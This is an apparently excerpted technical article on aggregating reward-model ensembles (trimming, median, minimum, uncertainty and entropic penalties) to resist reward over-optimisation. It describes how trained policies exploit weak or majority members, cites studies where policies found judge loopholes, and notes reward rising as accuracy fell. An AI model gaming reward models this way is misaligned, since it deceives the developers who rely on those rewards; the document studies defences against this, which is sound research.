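Trimming by MAD combines a high breakdown point with light trimming. Zuo proves that its breakdown point matches the median's when there are no ties and the cut-off is at least 1 MAD. Suppose member 4 also scores B at 6.0, so the scores are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 6.0 and 6.0. Dropping the lowest and highest scores leaves one 6.0 and gives an average of 2.1. The MAD is 0.2, so a cut-off of 3 MADs removes both outliers and gives an average of 0.1.

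Top-only trimming has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean, because a single very low score can still pull the average down without limit. If member 5 scored C at −150, the average after dropping the top score would be −36. But the breakdown point counts errors in both directions equally, while a policy searching for high rewards gains only from errors that raise them.

Davies and Gather prove that no rule whose result rises by c when all the scores rise by c can tolerate a larger share of wrong scores than the median before its result can be pushed arbitrarily far. When half of the scores move far away together, such a rule gives no way to tell which half is wrong. A developer can remove this limit by using outside knowledge to clip every score to a fixed range, which keeps the reward within that range however many scores are wrong. But a bounded error can still do harm. With scores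 clipped at 5, B's mean is 1.12, still above A's 1.00.

### Few settings in a small ensemble

With few members, symmetric trimming offers little to tune.

| Members | Dropped at each end | Scores averaged | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (mean) | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 (median) | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 (mean) | 5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2 (median) | 1 | 3/5 |
| 7 | 0 (mean) | 7 | 1/7 |
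| 7 | 1 | 5 | 2/7 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 3/7 |
| 7 | 3 (median) | 1 | 4/7 |

If the same number of scores is trimmed from each end, an ensemble of three reward models allows only the mean, with nothing trimmed, or the median. Five models allow one setting between the mean and the median, and seven allow two. If the number trimmed can differ between the two ends, ensembles of three, five and seven models allow 6, 15 and 28 settings in total, including the minimum and the maximum.

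Percentages are a poor way to specify the trimming for ensembles this small. Oliveira and colleagues cite Stephen Stigler's comparison on real datasets, in which a trimmed mean that drops 10% at each end was often among the best estimators. But 10% of five scores is half a score, which rounds down to zero, and a 10% trimmed mean is the same as the ordinary mean until the ensemble has ten members.

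## Computing the minimum and milder pessimistic scores

The minimum rule has nothing to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as a major advantage. Other pessimistic rules also lower the reward when members disagree, but a developer can set how strongly they do so.

### What the minimum guarantees

The minimum can't overstate a response's true quality as long as one member doesn't, and it can be a different member for each response.

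This limits how much quality a developer can lose by optimising the minimum. Let ŷ be the response with the highest minimum and y* the truly best response. Then

true(ŷ) ≥ min(ŷ) ≥ min(y*).

The first step holds because the minimum doesn't overstate ŷ, and the second because no response has a higher minimum than ŷ. The loss, true(y*) − true(ŷ), is therefore at most true(y*) − min(y*), which is how far the minimum understates the best response. This bound doesn't loosen as the policy finds more bad responses, provided that for each one, at least one member doesn't overstate it.

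True quality can still fall during optimisation. Suppose the true value of response A is 1.0 and that of response C, which member 5 misjudges, is 2.0. The minimum is below the true value for both, but a policy that moves from C to A raises its minimum reward from −1.5 to 0.8 while its true quality falls by half. The claim by Coste and colleagues that one member without an overestimate is enough to prevent over-optimisation is therefore a little too strong.

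### The mean minus a multiple of the variance

With k members whose scores are r₁ to r_k, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives

uncertainty-weighted score = mean − λ × variance, where variance = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean)².

Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. With this value, the three responses from the earlier example score as follows.

| Response | Mean | Variance | Uncertainty-weighted score | Minimum |
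|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.32 | 5.49 | −1.42 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.34 | 2.03 | 0.33 | −1.5 |

Both rules rank A first but differ on the other two. The uncertainty-weighted rule is milder than the minimum on C and much harsher on B. B's result of −1.42 is lower than any member's score for it, and Hahami and colleagues object that no weighting of the members could justify such a result. They also divide the squared deviations by k − 1 instead of k, which makes the variance of five scores a quarter larger and lowers B's result to −2.11, so the same λ gives a stronger penalty in their version.

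The low result for B comes from the way the penalty grows. If member i's score rises slightly, the mean rises at a rate of 1/k and the variance changes at a rate of (2/k)(rᵢ − mean). The result therefore changes at a rate of

(1/k) × [1 − 2λ(rᵢ − mean)].

Raising a member's score lowers the result once that score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is 1 point for λ = 0.5. With the other four scores for B held fixed, the result peaks at 0.27 when member 3 gives B a score of 1.4. It drops below the minimum score, 0.0, when member 3's score passes about 3.2, and it is −274 when member 3's score is 60.

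This protects strongly against an exploit of member 3, but it also produces rankings that are hard to defend. A response that all five members score at 0 gets 0 and beats B, although no member prefers it to B. Economists found the same problem with investors who weigh average return against variance. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, compare an investment that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and one that pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. With λ = 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second only 0.56, although the second never pays less than the first.

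The repair is to clip the highest values before computing the mean and variance. The clipping level is the highest one at which no value exceeds the new mean by more than 1/(2λ). For B, this lowers member 3's score from 6.0 to 1.4 and gives a result of 0.27. A and C need no clipping, so they keep their results of 0.99 and 0.33, and the order stays A, C, B. The repaired result never falls when a member's score rises, and it never drops below the minimum. It takes almost no compute, and it suits reward ensembles because it limits the influence of a high outlier without imposing a huge penalty for it.

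### An adversary who reweights the members

Hahami and colleagues derive a different pessimistic reward from an imaginary adversary, who can shift weight from high-scoring members to low-scoring ones before averaging but must pay to do it. Let qᵢ be the weight on member i. Equal weights cost nothing, and any other weights cost b times their KL divergence from equal weights. The reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

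reward = minimum over q of [Σ qᵢrᵢ + b Σ qᵢ log(k qᵢ)].

The weights must sum to 1, so at the lowest point the derivative with respect to each weight, rᵢ + b log(k qᵢ) + b, has the same value for every member. That makes qᵢ proportional to exp(−rᵢ/b). If M is the average of exp(−rᵢ/b) over the members, then k qᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/b)/M, and b log(k qᵢ) = −rᵢ − b log M. Substituting this into the total cancels the scores and leaves

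entropic reward = −b log M = −b log[(1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/b)].

With b = 1, the adversary puts 90% of the weight for C on member 5. The weighted average is −1.13, and adding the penalty of 1.13 gives an entropic reward of 0.00. For B, the adversary takes almost all the weight off member 3, and the entropic reward is 0.37. Raising member 3's score from 6 to 60 changes B's entropic reward by less than 0.001.

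The penalty coefficient b controls how pessimistic the reward is. When b is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the reward approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest score and the reward approaches the minimum. Moving all the weight to one member adds a penalty of b log k, or 1.61b for five members, so the entropic reward is always between the minimum and the minimum plus b log k.

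The connection with the uncertainty-weighted rule comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/b:

entropic reward = mean − variance/(2b) + (third central moment)/(6b²) − …

For normally distributed scores, every term after the variance is zero, leaving the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2b). The table compares the two on the example, using this λ for each b.

| b | Entropic: A | Entropic: B | Entropic: C | Uncertainty-weighted: A | Uncertainty-weighted: B | Uncertainty-weighted: C |
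|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.99 | −1.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.12 | −1.34 | 0.90 | −26.11 | −8.79 |

At b = 10 the rules nearly agree, and neither is pessimistic enough to put A first. At b = 1 they rank B and C in opposite orders. The variance counts high and low outliers equally, while the entropic reward depends little on high outliers and strongly on low ones. The third term of the expansion accounts for part of this difference, adding 3.20 to B and subtracting 0.71 from C at b = 1.

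Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, so that the developer has one fewer number to choose. They acknowledge that the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in reinforcement learning. Setting b to that value would give λ = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n, so it is safer to tune b separately.

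Uncertainty alone isn't a reason for pessimism, either. The same paper starts from a Bayesian model in which the probability that a response is optimal is proportional to exp(r/b), and averages that probability over the uncertain reward. The resulting score is +b log of the mean of exp(r/b), which rises with disagreement. At b = 1, B scores 4.40 and A scores 1.01. The case for lowering uncertain scores depends on the assumption that something, here the optimiser, is searching for the members' mistakes.

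### Estimating disagreement from five scores

Five scores give a poor estimate of a variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the relative error of an estimate from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five members. One time in ten, the estimate is less than 27% of the variance of a very large ensemble, and equally often it is more than 1.9 times that variance. Reducing the error to 25% would take 33 members.

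This adds noise to the reward. If the true variance is 1 and λ is 0.5, the penalty should be 0.5, but its standard deviation across responses is about 0.35. An optimiser that selects high rewards will favour responses on which the five members agree by chance.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the uncertainty-weighted form as the default for small ensembles because higher moments are even harder to estimate, but the results for B are a reason to hesitate. The entropic formula can be applied directly to the five scores without estimating any moments, and its result always lies between the minimum and the mean. However, a small ensemble often misses the lowest scores that a larger one would contain, so the result is too high on average, and at small b a single low score dominates it. At small b, these problems are still milder than a reward of −26 for a response whose lowest score is 0.

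### The j-th lowest score

Sorting the scores and taking the j-th lowest gives a family of rules that includes the minimum (j = 1) and, for an ensemble of five reward models, the median (j = 3).

| Response | j = 1 (minimum) | j = 2 | j = 3 (median) | j = 4 | j = 5 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| C | −1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

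The second-lowest score is a natural compromise for a developer who trusts most members but not every low score. It is too high only if at least four of the five members score the response too high, and a single score that is far too low can lower it only by a limited amount. On C it is almost the same as the median, since only one member gives C a low score.

Cassel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quantile of Means*, prove a guarantee for a rule of this kind. They split a set of non-negative measurements into batches, compute a slightly reduced average for each batch, and take a low quantile of the averages. Each batch's average has at least a 1 in 13 chance of falling below the true mean, so with enough independent batches, a few almost certainly do. Their proof requires 78 batches for 95% confidence that the result, the second-lowest average, does not exceed the true mean. They use the method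 to estimate losses, where a low estimate encourages exploration, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward that should not be overstated. The independence assumption doesn't carry over, because reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to make related errors.

The minimum also becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *OrderGrad* that the j-th lowest of k independent values corresponds roughly to the j/(k + 1) quantile. The minimum of five scores is therefore near the 17th percentile of the scores a very large ensemble would give, and the minimum of 11 is near the 8th. To be about as pessimistic with 11 members as with the minimum of five, a developer would take the second-lowest score.

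Parmas and colleagues take a weighted average of the sorted rewards of several sampled responses. The same formula can combine several members' scores for one response, and it includes the mean, the median, trimmed means and the minimum as special cases. A developer can use it to blend the minimum and the median, with weights w and 1 − w. A then scores 1.0 − 0.2w and C scores 2.0 − 3.5w. C ranks first as long as w is below about 0.30.

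### A median across labellers, then a worst case

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) combine a median with a worst case for a different setting, in which labellers have different preferences and may misreport them to steer the policy. They prove that under an existing method that maximises average welfare, a single labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off labeller is also open to manipulation.

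Their method assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. It has four steps:

1. Fit each labeller's weights by maximum likelihood, using that labeller's n comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Draw a confidence set around each labeller's fitted weights, with a radius of about √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where k is now the number of labellers and δ is the permitted chance of failure.
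3. Choose one point from each set and take the median of each feature's weight across labellers. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favourable member of that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Taking the median limits how much any one labeller can gain by exaggerating, and taking the worst case accounts for estimation error. With high probability, a labeller gains at most a constant times κ√((d + log(k/δ))/n) by misreporting, where κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover some possible policies poorly. The possible gain shrinks towards zero as each labeller provides more comparisons, but it never disappears.

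The drawback is slower learning. The bound on lost welfare has one term that shrinks as the number of labellers grows, roughly as √(d/k), and another that grows as k√(d/n). If the number of labellers doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The extra factor of k remains even if all the labellers have identical preferences. The guarantees also require that policies can vary the average value of each feature independently of the others, which real language models may not be able to do.

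Complete protection from manipulation would sacrifice more welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without that extra assumption, any fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best achievable welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of labellers. With five labellers, that is 20%. The risk of manipulation also depends on how labellers can lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule when labellers answer without randomness and can misreport only which response they prefer, not how strongly.

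Scoring a response with the median of the fitted weights can give a different result from taking the median of the scores. Suppose three labellers weight two features as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a response has a value of 1 on both features. The labellers' scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the median score is 1. The median weight on each feature is 0, so the median weights give the response a score of 0.

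This method also uses a single worst-case set of weights, the one least favourable for the policy's average over all prompts, whereas the minimum rule can use a different member for every response. With the same candidate sets of weights, this method is therefore never more pessimistic than the minimum rule. It can't be applied as it stands to separately trained neural networks, because a weight in one network has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in another.

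### Cheaper forms of the minimum

Running five full reward models on every response takes about five times as much computation as running one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead put three scoring layers, or heads, on one shared network and took the lowest of their scores. In their tests, this performed about as well as three separate models.

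*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten heads on one frozen network with 2 billion parameters. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble adds only 20,480 trainable parameters, and one pass through the network produces all ten scores. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, about the same as a single model.

Heads on a shared network can become too similar to be useful. To prevent this, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a training penalty that keeps each head's weights close to their own random starting values. It also adds a centring penalty like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses a similar pair of penalties. Neither penalty helps with a flaw in the shared network, because such a flaw affects every head's input.

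Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward, which is β times the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to these implied rewards. Its method splits the data into separate subsets and trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, on each one. Each adapter gives one member of the ensemble. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it, after removing each member's prompt offset.

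Summing these minima over all possible responses is infeasible, so the method samples without computing the total. One member proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest member probability divided by the proposer's. For example, ignoring the offset correction, if three members give a response probabilities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06 and the first one proposes it, the sampler accepts it 20% of the time. The sampler rejects more proposals when the members disagree more. A faster approximation takes the lowest probability for each token instead of for the whole response.

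Barla and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the responses of a good policy, not those of every possible policy. The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and it requires many ensemble members. With ten prompts, ten responses and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives 35 members, though two or three were enough to stop over-optimisation in their experiments. Adding members leaves less data for each, so they advise using the smallest number that keeps the estimates pessimistic. The method doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it is suitable only for the last stage of training.

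## How many members a policy must fool under each rule

The minimum's breakdown point is no better than the mean's, because the breakdown point counts both upward and downward errors. The minimum ranks first if we count only upward errors, the kind a policy gains from.

### Counting upward and downward errors

The j-th lowest of k scores is above a value t only if at least k − j + 1 scores are above t, and below t only if at least j scores are below t. A policy must therefore fool k − j + 1 members to raise the j-th lowest score above every accurate member's score. Pulling the result below every accurate score takes j members that err downwards. The table gives both counts for an ensemble of five, assuming large errors for the averages.

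| Rule | Members that must err upwards | Members that must err downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (j = 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Second-lowest (j = 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Median (j = 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Mean without the top two | 3 | 1 |
| Mean of the middle three | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of all five | 1 | 1 |

When the rule takes the j-th lowest of k scores, the number of members a policy must fool to raise the result and the number that must err low to reduce it add up to k + 1, or six here. A policy must fool two more members under the minimum than under the median, but the minimum tolerates two fewer low errors.

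A policy that fools too few members can still raise its score a little. If it fools the two members that give response A its lowest scores, the median rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the highest of the three accurate scores, and no further.

The uncertainty-weighted rule instead limits how far the result can rise unless all five members are fooled. Suppose all five agree on a response and some of them then start to overrate it by the same amount. With λ = 0.5, one member can raise the result by at most 0.125, three by at most 0.75 and four by at most 2. Errors larger than the size that gives these maximums lower the result. The corresponding limits for the entropic reward with b = 1 are 0.22, 0.92 and 1.61.

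Research on attacks against image classifiers uses the same counts. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) compares three ways to combine classifiers: accept a label only if all the models agree, accept the majority's label, or average the models' outputs. If one model provably resists every small change to an image, no such change can make all the models agree on a wrong label. The same method can certify a majority vote only if more than half of the models are individually robust, and Jonas and Evans found this way of certifying majority votes almost useless for large ensembles. Their unanimous ensemble can also reject an image outright, whereas a reward ensemble can only give a low score, and best-of-n still has to return one of its candidates.

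### One hundred candidates

Suppose each sampled response has a 0.1 chance of fooling each of five members, independently. The chance that it fools three or more is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

and the chance that it fools all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If q is the chance for one response, the chance of at least one success among n candidates is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The last column adds a 1% chance that a response fools every member at once.

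| Rule | Members to fool | One response | 100 responses | 100 responses, 1% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 1 | 0.41 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Mean of the middle three | 2 | 0.081 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Median | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Second-lowest | 4 | 0.00046 | 0.045 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

Fooling enough members doesn't guarantee a bad outcome, because the inflated score must also beat that of the best sound response. The difference between the median and the minimum is much larger when errors are independent than when 1% of responses fool every member. With independent errors, the minimum reaches an even chance of being fooled at about 69,000 candidates, and the median at 81. When 1% of responses fool every member, those numbers fall to 69 and 38.

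A median needs more members than the minimum to be as hard to fool. If each member is fooled independently with probability 0.1, a response fools all three members of a three-member ensemble, as the minimum requires, with probability 0.001. A median needs nine members to bring the probability that low. The response must then fool five members instead of three, but any of the 126 possible groups of five is enough.

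### How the largest error grows with search

The calculation above treats a member as either fooled or not, but the size of the error matters too. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out the well-known consequence that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed values is large, it is usually because one value is extreme rather than because both are fairly large. A mean is a sum divided by a constant, so one extreme error is enough to inflate it.

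Suppose the chance that a member's error exceeds t falls as t⁻ᵃ, independently across five members. For large t, the chances that the combined error exceeds t are then roughly

- mean: 5 × (5t)⁻ᵃ, because one error must exceed 5t
- median: 10 × t⁻³ᵃ, because three errors must exceed t and there are ten groups of three
- minimum: t⁻⁵ᵃ, because all five must exceed t.

*On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics* (Ravi and Manohar, 2015) gives the general formula for the distribution of the k-th highest value and proves that raising a power-law tail to the power k multiplies its exponent by k. With a = 2, the chance of an error above 10 is about 1 in 500 under the mean, 1 in 100,000 under the median and 1 in 10 billion under the minimum.

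Setting n times these probabilities equal to 1 gives the approximate size of the largest error among n candidates. The table gives this size for three kinds of tail, with only the leading term kept in the last two rows.

| Tail of each member's error | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, t⁻² | (n/5)^(1/2) | (10n)^(1/6) | n^(1/10) |
| exp(−√t) | (log n)²/5 | (log n)²/9 | (log n)²/25 |
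| Normal, standard deviation 1 | √(2 log n/5) | √(2 log n/3) | √(2 log n/5) |

With the power law, searching 1,000 times as many candidates makes the largest error about 32 times as large under the mean, 3.2 times under the median and twice under the minimum. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the family that includes the middle row in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that if the tail falls as exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1, the expected maximum of n values grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ).

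The last row gives a reason not to use the median by default. If errors are independent and normal, the mean resists search better than the median. The chance that the combined error exceeds two standard deviations of a single member's error is about 1 in 260,000 for the mean and 1 in 9,000 for the median. Within the exp(−t^θ) family, the median overtakes the mean only when θ is below log 3/log 5, or about 0.68. The minimum beats the median in every row, although part of its apparent lead comes from scoring every response low, which doesn't improve the ranking.

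The median and minimum also don't make a heavy tail light, since a power law with exponent −5a is still a power law. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields responses no better than average. This applies to all three rules under the power law above, though the median and minimum delay it, possibly far beyond any search a developer could run.

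It is unclear which row describes real reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 sequences from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, but found only modest scores on text that the chat model would almost never produce. Zhang and colleagues agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found a heavier upper tail when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with token sequences that need not form readable text. Ordinary training may never reach such sequences, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on a tail measured before optimisation.

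### What changes when the policy learns

Training can make errors more frequent than they are under random sampling. If a set of responses has probability q under the starting policy, then producing only responses from that set requires a KL divergence of −log q nats. In the example with independent errors, this is 4.8 nats for responses that fool the median and 11.5 nats for those that fool the minimum. Best-of-n with 12,500 samples reaches 8.4 nats, which lies between the two. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Coste and colleagues report that most of their PPO runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150, which is a loose limit. At their KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for moving 11.5 nats is only 0.12 points of reward. Training can therefore easily reach a rare exploit of the minimum if the exploit raises the reward by more than that.

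Both rules reward partial progress, so a policy can reach in small steps a response that fools the ensemble, even if it would almost never have sampled that response at the start. Under the minimum, the reward rises whenever the lowest member's score rises. Training can raise that score until a different member is lowest, then raise that member's score. Under the median, training does the same with whichever member is in the middle.

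*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives some direct evidence on which errors a policy finds first. In each run, a small language model trained on mathematics problems with a single AI judge as its only source of reward. For each known type of flawed answer, the researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs of the main experiment, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited had the highest product. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In some runs, a flaw with a higher acceptance rate took over later. The researchers had to plant the flawed answers in the policy's earlier training because it hardly ever produced them by itself, so the result concerns the order in which a policy exploits flaws, not how often it exploits them.

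A response fools the median whenever it fools a majority of the members, even if that majority consists of the weakest ones. Suppose a response fools the five members with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001. Under random sampling with independent errors, it fools the median 1.3% of the time, and it fools all three weak members 0.8% of the time. A policy that learns the flaws of those three can ignore the other two. If the developer makes the strongest member ten times harder to fool, the minimum also becomes ten times harder to fool, but the three weak members are as easy to fool as before.

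The median is only as hard to fool as the majority that is easiest to fool, while the minimum is at least as hard to fool as the strongest member. One excellent reward model therefore strengthens the minimum a lot, but a median of five needs at least three good ones, because otherwise the weak members form a majority.

An attacker can deliberately search for the majority that is easiest to fool. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes an attack on image classifiers that targets just enough models to overturn a vote, and tries every such group in turn. This is slow for large ensembles, but five members have only ten groups of three. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) reports that there was often a small change to an image that fooled all the classifiers at once. These attackers could inspect the models, whereas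 a policy learns only from the combined reward, so its search is less efficient, though it gets a great many attempts.

Guarantees that assume random sampling can fail when a policy is trained against the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound for the mean to searches that use earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors on each new candidate remain as well behaved as before, given all earlier candidates and scores. They say that training a policy can violate this condition.

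Experiments with the mean are consistent with this. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy against the mean of members that learned from noiseless labels, the variance across members almost tripled, as one would expect if the policy was finding responses that only some members overrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four language models as the reward for solving school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so this was a weaker defence than four independent members, and the result doesn't show how many of the four the policy had fooled.

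### A member that scores everything low

Taking the minimum protects against inflated scores, but it also lets a single broken member set the ensemble's score by scoring too low. This happens in practice with language models that write out their scores as text. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes a setup in which a judge's score defaults to zero if the software can't read its output. Across 13 judges, the average failure rate was 0.59% on one dataset and 3.38% on another. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual examples in the second dataset.

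Suppose five judges each fail 3.38% of the time, independently, and a failure is scored as zero, the bottom of the scale. Failures alone then make the minimum zero for 16% of responses, but the median zero for only 0.04%. Acharya and colleagues found that real failures tend to coincide, which lowers the first figure and raises the second. If failures depend on the response, for example because a judge handles some languages badly, training on the minimum steers the policy away from those languages. The obvious fix is to treat a failed score as missing and combine the others.

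Reward models output a number directly, so they don't have this fault, but one can still give scores that are far too low for other reasons, such as receiving its input in the wrong format. If it gives every response to a prompt the same low score, the minimum is constant and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A broken member whose scores vary is more dangerous, because the minimum is then effectively that member's score. Suppose four members score the policy's current responses at 1.0 and member 5 scores them 4 points too low, at −3.0. The policy then finds a style that raises member 5's score to −1.0 and lowers the other four to −0.9. The minimum rises by 2 points, even though the other four scores, and therefore the median, fall by 1.9. The minimum still doesn't overstate the quality of any response here, but that doesn't stop the policy from getting a higher reward by fooling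 only one member.

Centring the scores removes a constant shortfall like this one, but it doesn't help if the member is low only on certain kinds of response. The second-lowest score is then a better safeguard, because it equals the minimum of the other four members' scores wherever member 5 is lowest.

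## What trimming and pessimism cost in bias and lost signal

Trimming and taking the minimum both discard scores, most of which are informative as long as no policy is exploiting the ensemble. The table gives the bias and lost signal calculated for an idealised ensemble of five reward models whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rule | Average error | Variance of the error | Better of two responses ranked first | Share of best-of-16 gain kept |
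|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.200 | 79% | 91% |
| Mean of the middle three | 0 | 0.227 | 77% | 90% |
| Median | 0 | 0.287 | 75% | 88% |
| Minimum | −1.16 | 0.448 | 70% | 85% |

The fourth column is calculated for two responses, one of which is truly 0.5 better than the other. The last column compares the rule's gain over a random pick with the gain from picking the truly best of 16 responses, assuming true quality has a standard deviation of 1 across responses.

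Dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging adds little noise. The trimmed mean is as noisy as the plain mean of 4.4 members, while the median is as noisy as the mean of 3.5 and the minimum as the mean of 2.2. In best-of-16 selection, the minimum loses slightly less than its variance suggests, because its largest errors are mostly downward and selection favours high scores.

For the mean, the last column is the correlation between the combined score and true quality among responses to one prompt. Real judges roughly follow this relation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested five language models as judges, each choosing among four responses to about 500 prompts. The share of the possible gain they captured ranged from 19% for a judge with a correlation of 0.23 to 69% for one with 0.70.

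Correlated errors narrow the differences between rules, because no rule removes the error that all members share. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean keeps 79% of the gain, the median 78% and the minimum 77%. Afrin and Shihab could not distinguish between the rules when five evaluators chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum picked a correct solution on 13 problems and the mean on 12. The test was weak because the small model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right.

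### A shift that depends on the response

The minimum's average error is −1.16 times the standard deviation of the members' errors. If this shift were the same for every response, it would cancel in any comparison, as a prompt offset does under the mean. It doesn't fully cancel because members disagree more about some responses than about others.

Suppose a prompt has a conventional answer and a novel one, and the members' errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the conventional answer and 1 on the novel one. The minimum understates the conventional answer by 0.35 on average and the novel one by 1.16, so the novel answer needs to be 0.81 better to get the same average score. If it is 0.5 better, the mean ranks it first 86% of the time, the median 81%, and the minimum about a third of the time.

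Pessimism penalizes an answer that is unusual for its prompt, such as a correct proof by an unfamiliar route, because the members disagree more about it than about the other answers. A question's difficulty alone doesn't cause this problem. If members disagree equally about every answer to a hard question, all the scores drop by the same amount.

The uncertainty-weighted rule is also biased against the novel answer, but its penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, it subtracts 0.4 times that square on average, or 0.04 from the conventional answer and 0.40 from the novel one. Both penalties are smaller than the minimum's, but the rule becomes harsher than the minimum once the standard deviation exceeds about 2.9.

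*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies an uncertainty penalty to best-of-n, states that such penalties must be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones to succeed. These penalties catch exploits because exploits are atypical, but they also lower the scores of excellent answers that are atypical. In reinforcement learning, too large a penalty can stop the policy from exploring. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested several weights for its uncertainty penalty. A weight of 10 worked best, and at 50 the policy failed to explore or to learn a stable strategy.

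### When the median is biased

The median has no average error when the members' errors are symmetric around zero, but skewed errors shift it. Suppose most members slightly overrate a certain kind of response and occasionally one underrates it badly, with errors that average zero. If the errors follow a mirrored exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the median of five is 0.22 too high on average and the mean of the middle three is 0.16 too high. This upward error affects rankings because only responses of that kind receive it. Errors skewed the other way lower the median by the same 0.22, which is usually welcome because responses that occasionally get large overestimates are the ones a policy could exploit.

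Ignoring rare low scores biases the median only if those scores carry information. The median is right to ignore them if they are mistakes, but if a minority of the reward models scored a response low because of a real fault, the median overrates that response by more than the mean does.

The minority is sometimes right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined panels of three language models that checked claims against evidence. In 27 cases, the panel chose one side even though the evidence conflicted. All three judges made this mistake in 14 cases, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had flagged the conflict. The count covers only the panel's errors, so it doesn't show how often a lone dissenter is wrong.

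*DLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark, scores responses by the median of three judges to limit the effect of one judge who is too strict or too lenient. It compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of scores. On the two criteria that need the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would have moved more than half of the results by over 0.05. When the scores are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, which hides the one judge's objection, while the mean falls to 0.67.

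### What one low score is evidence of
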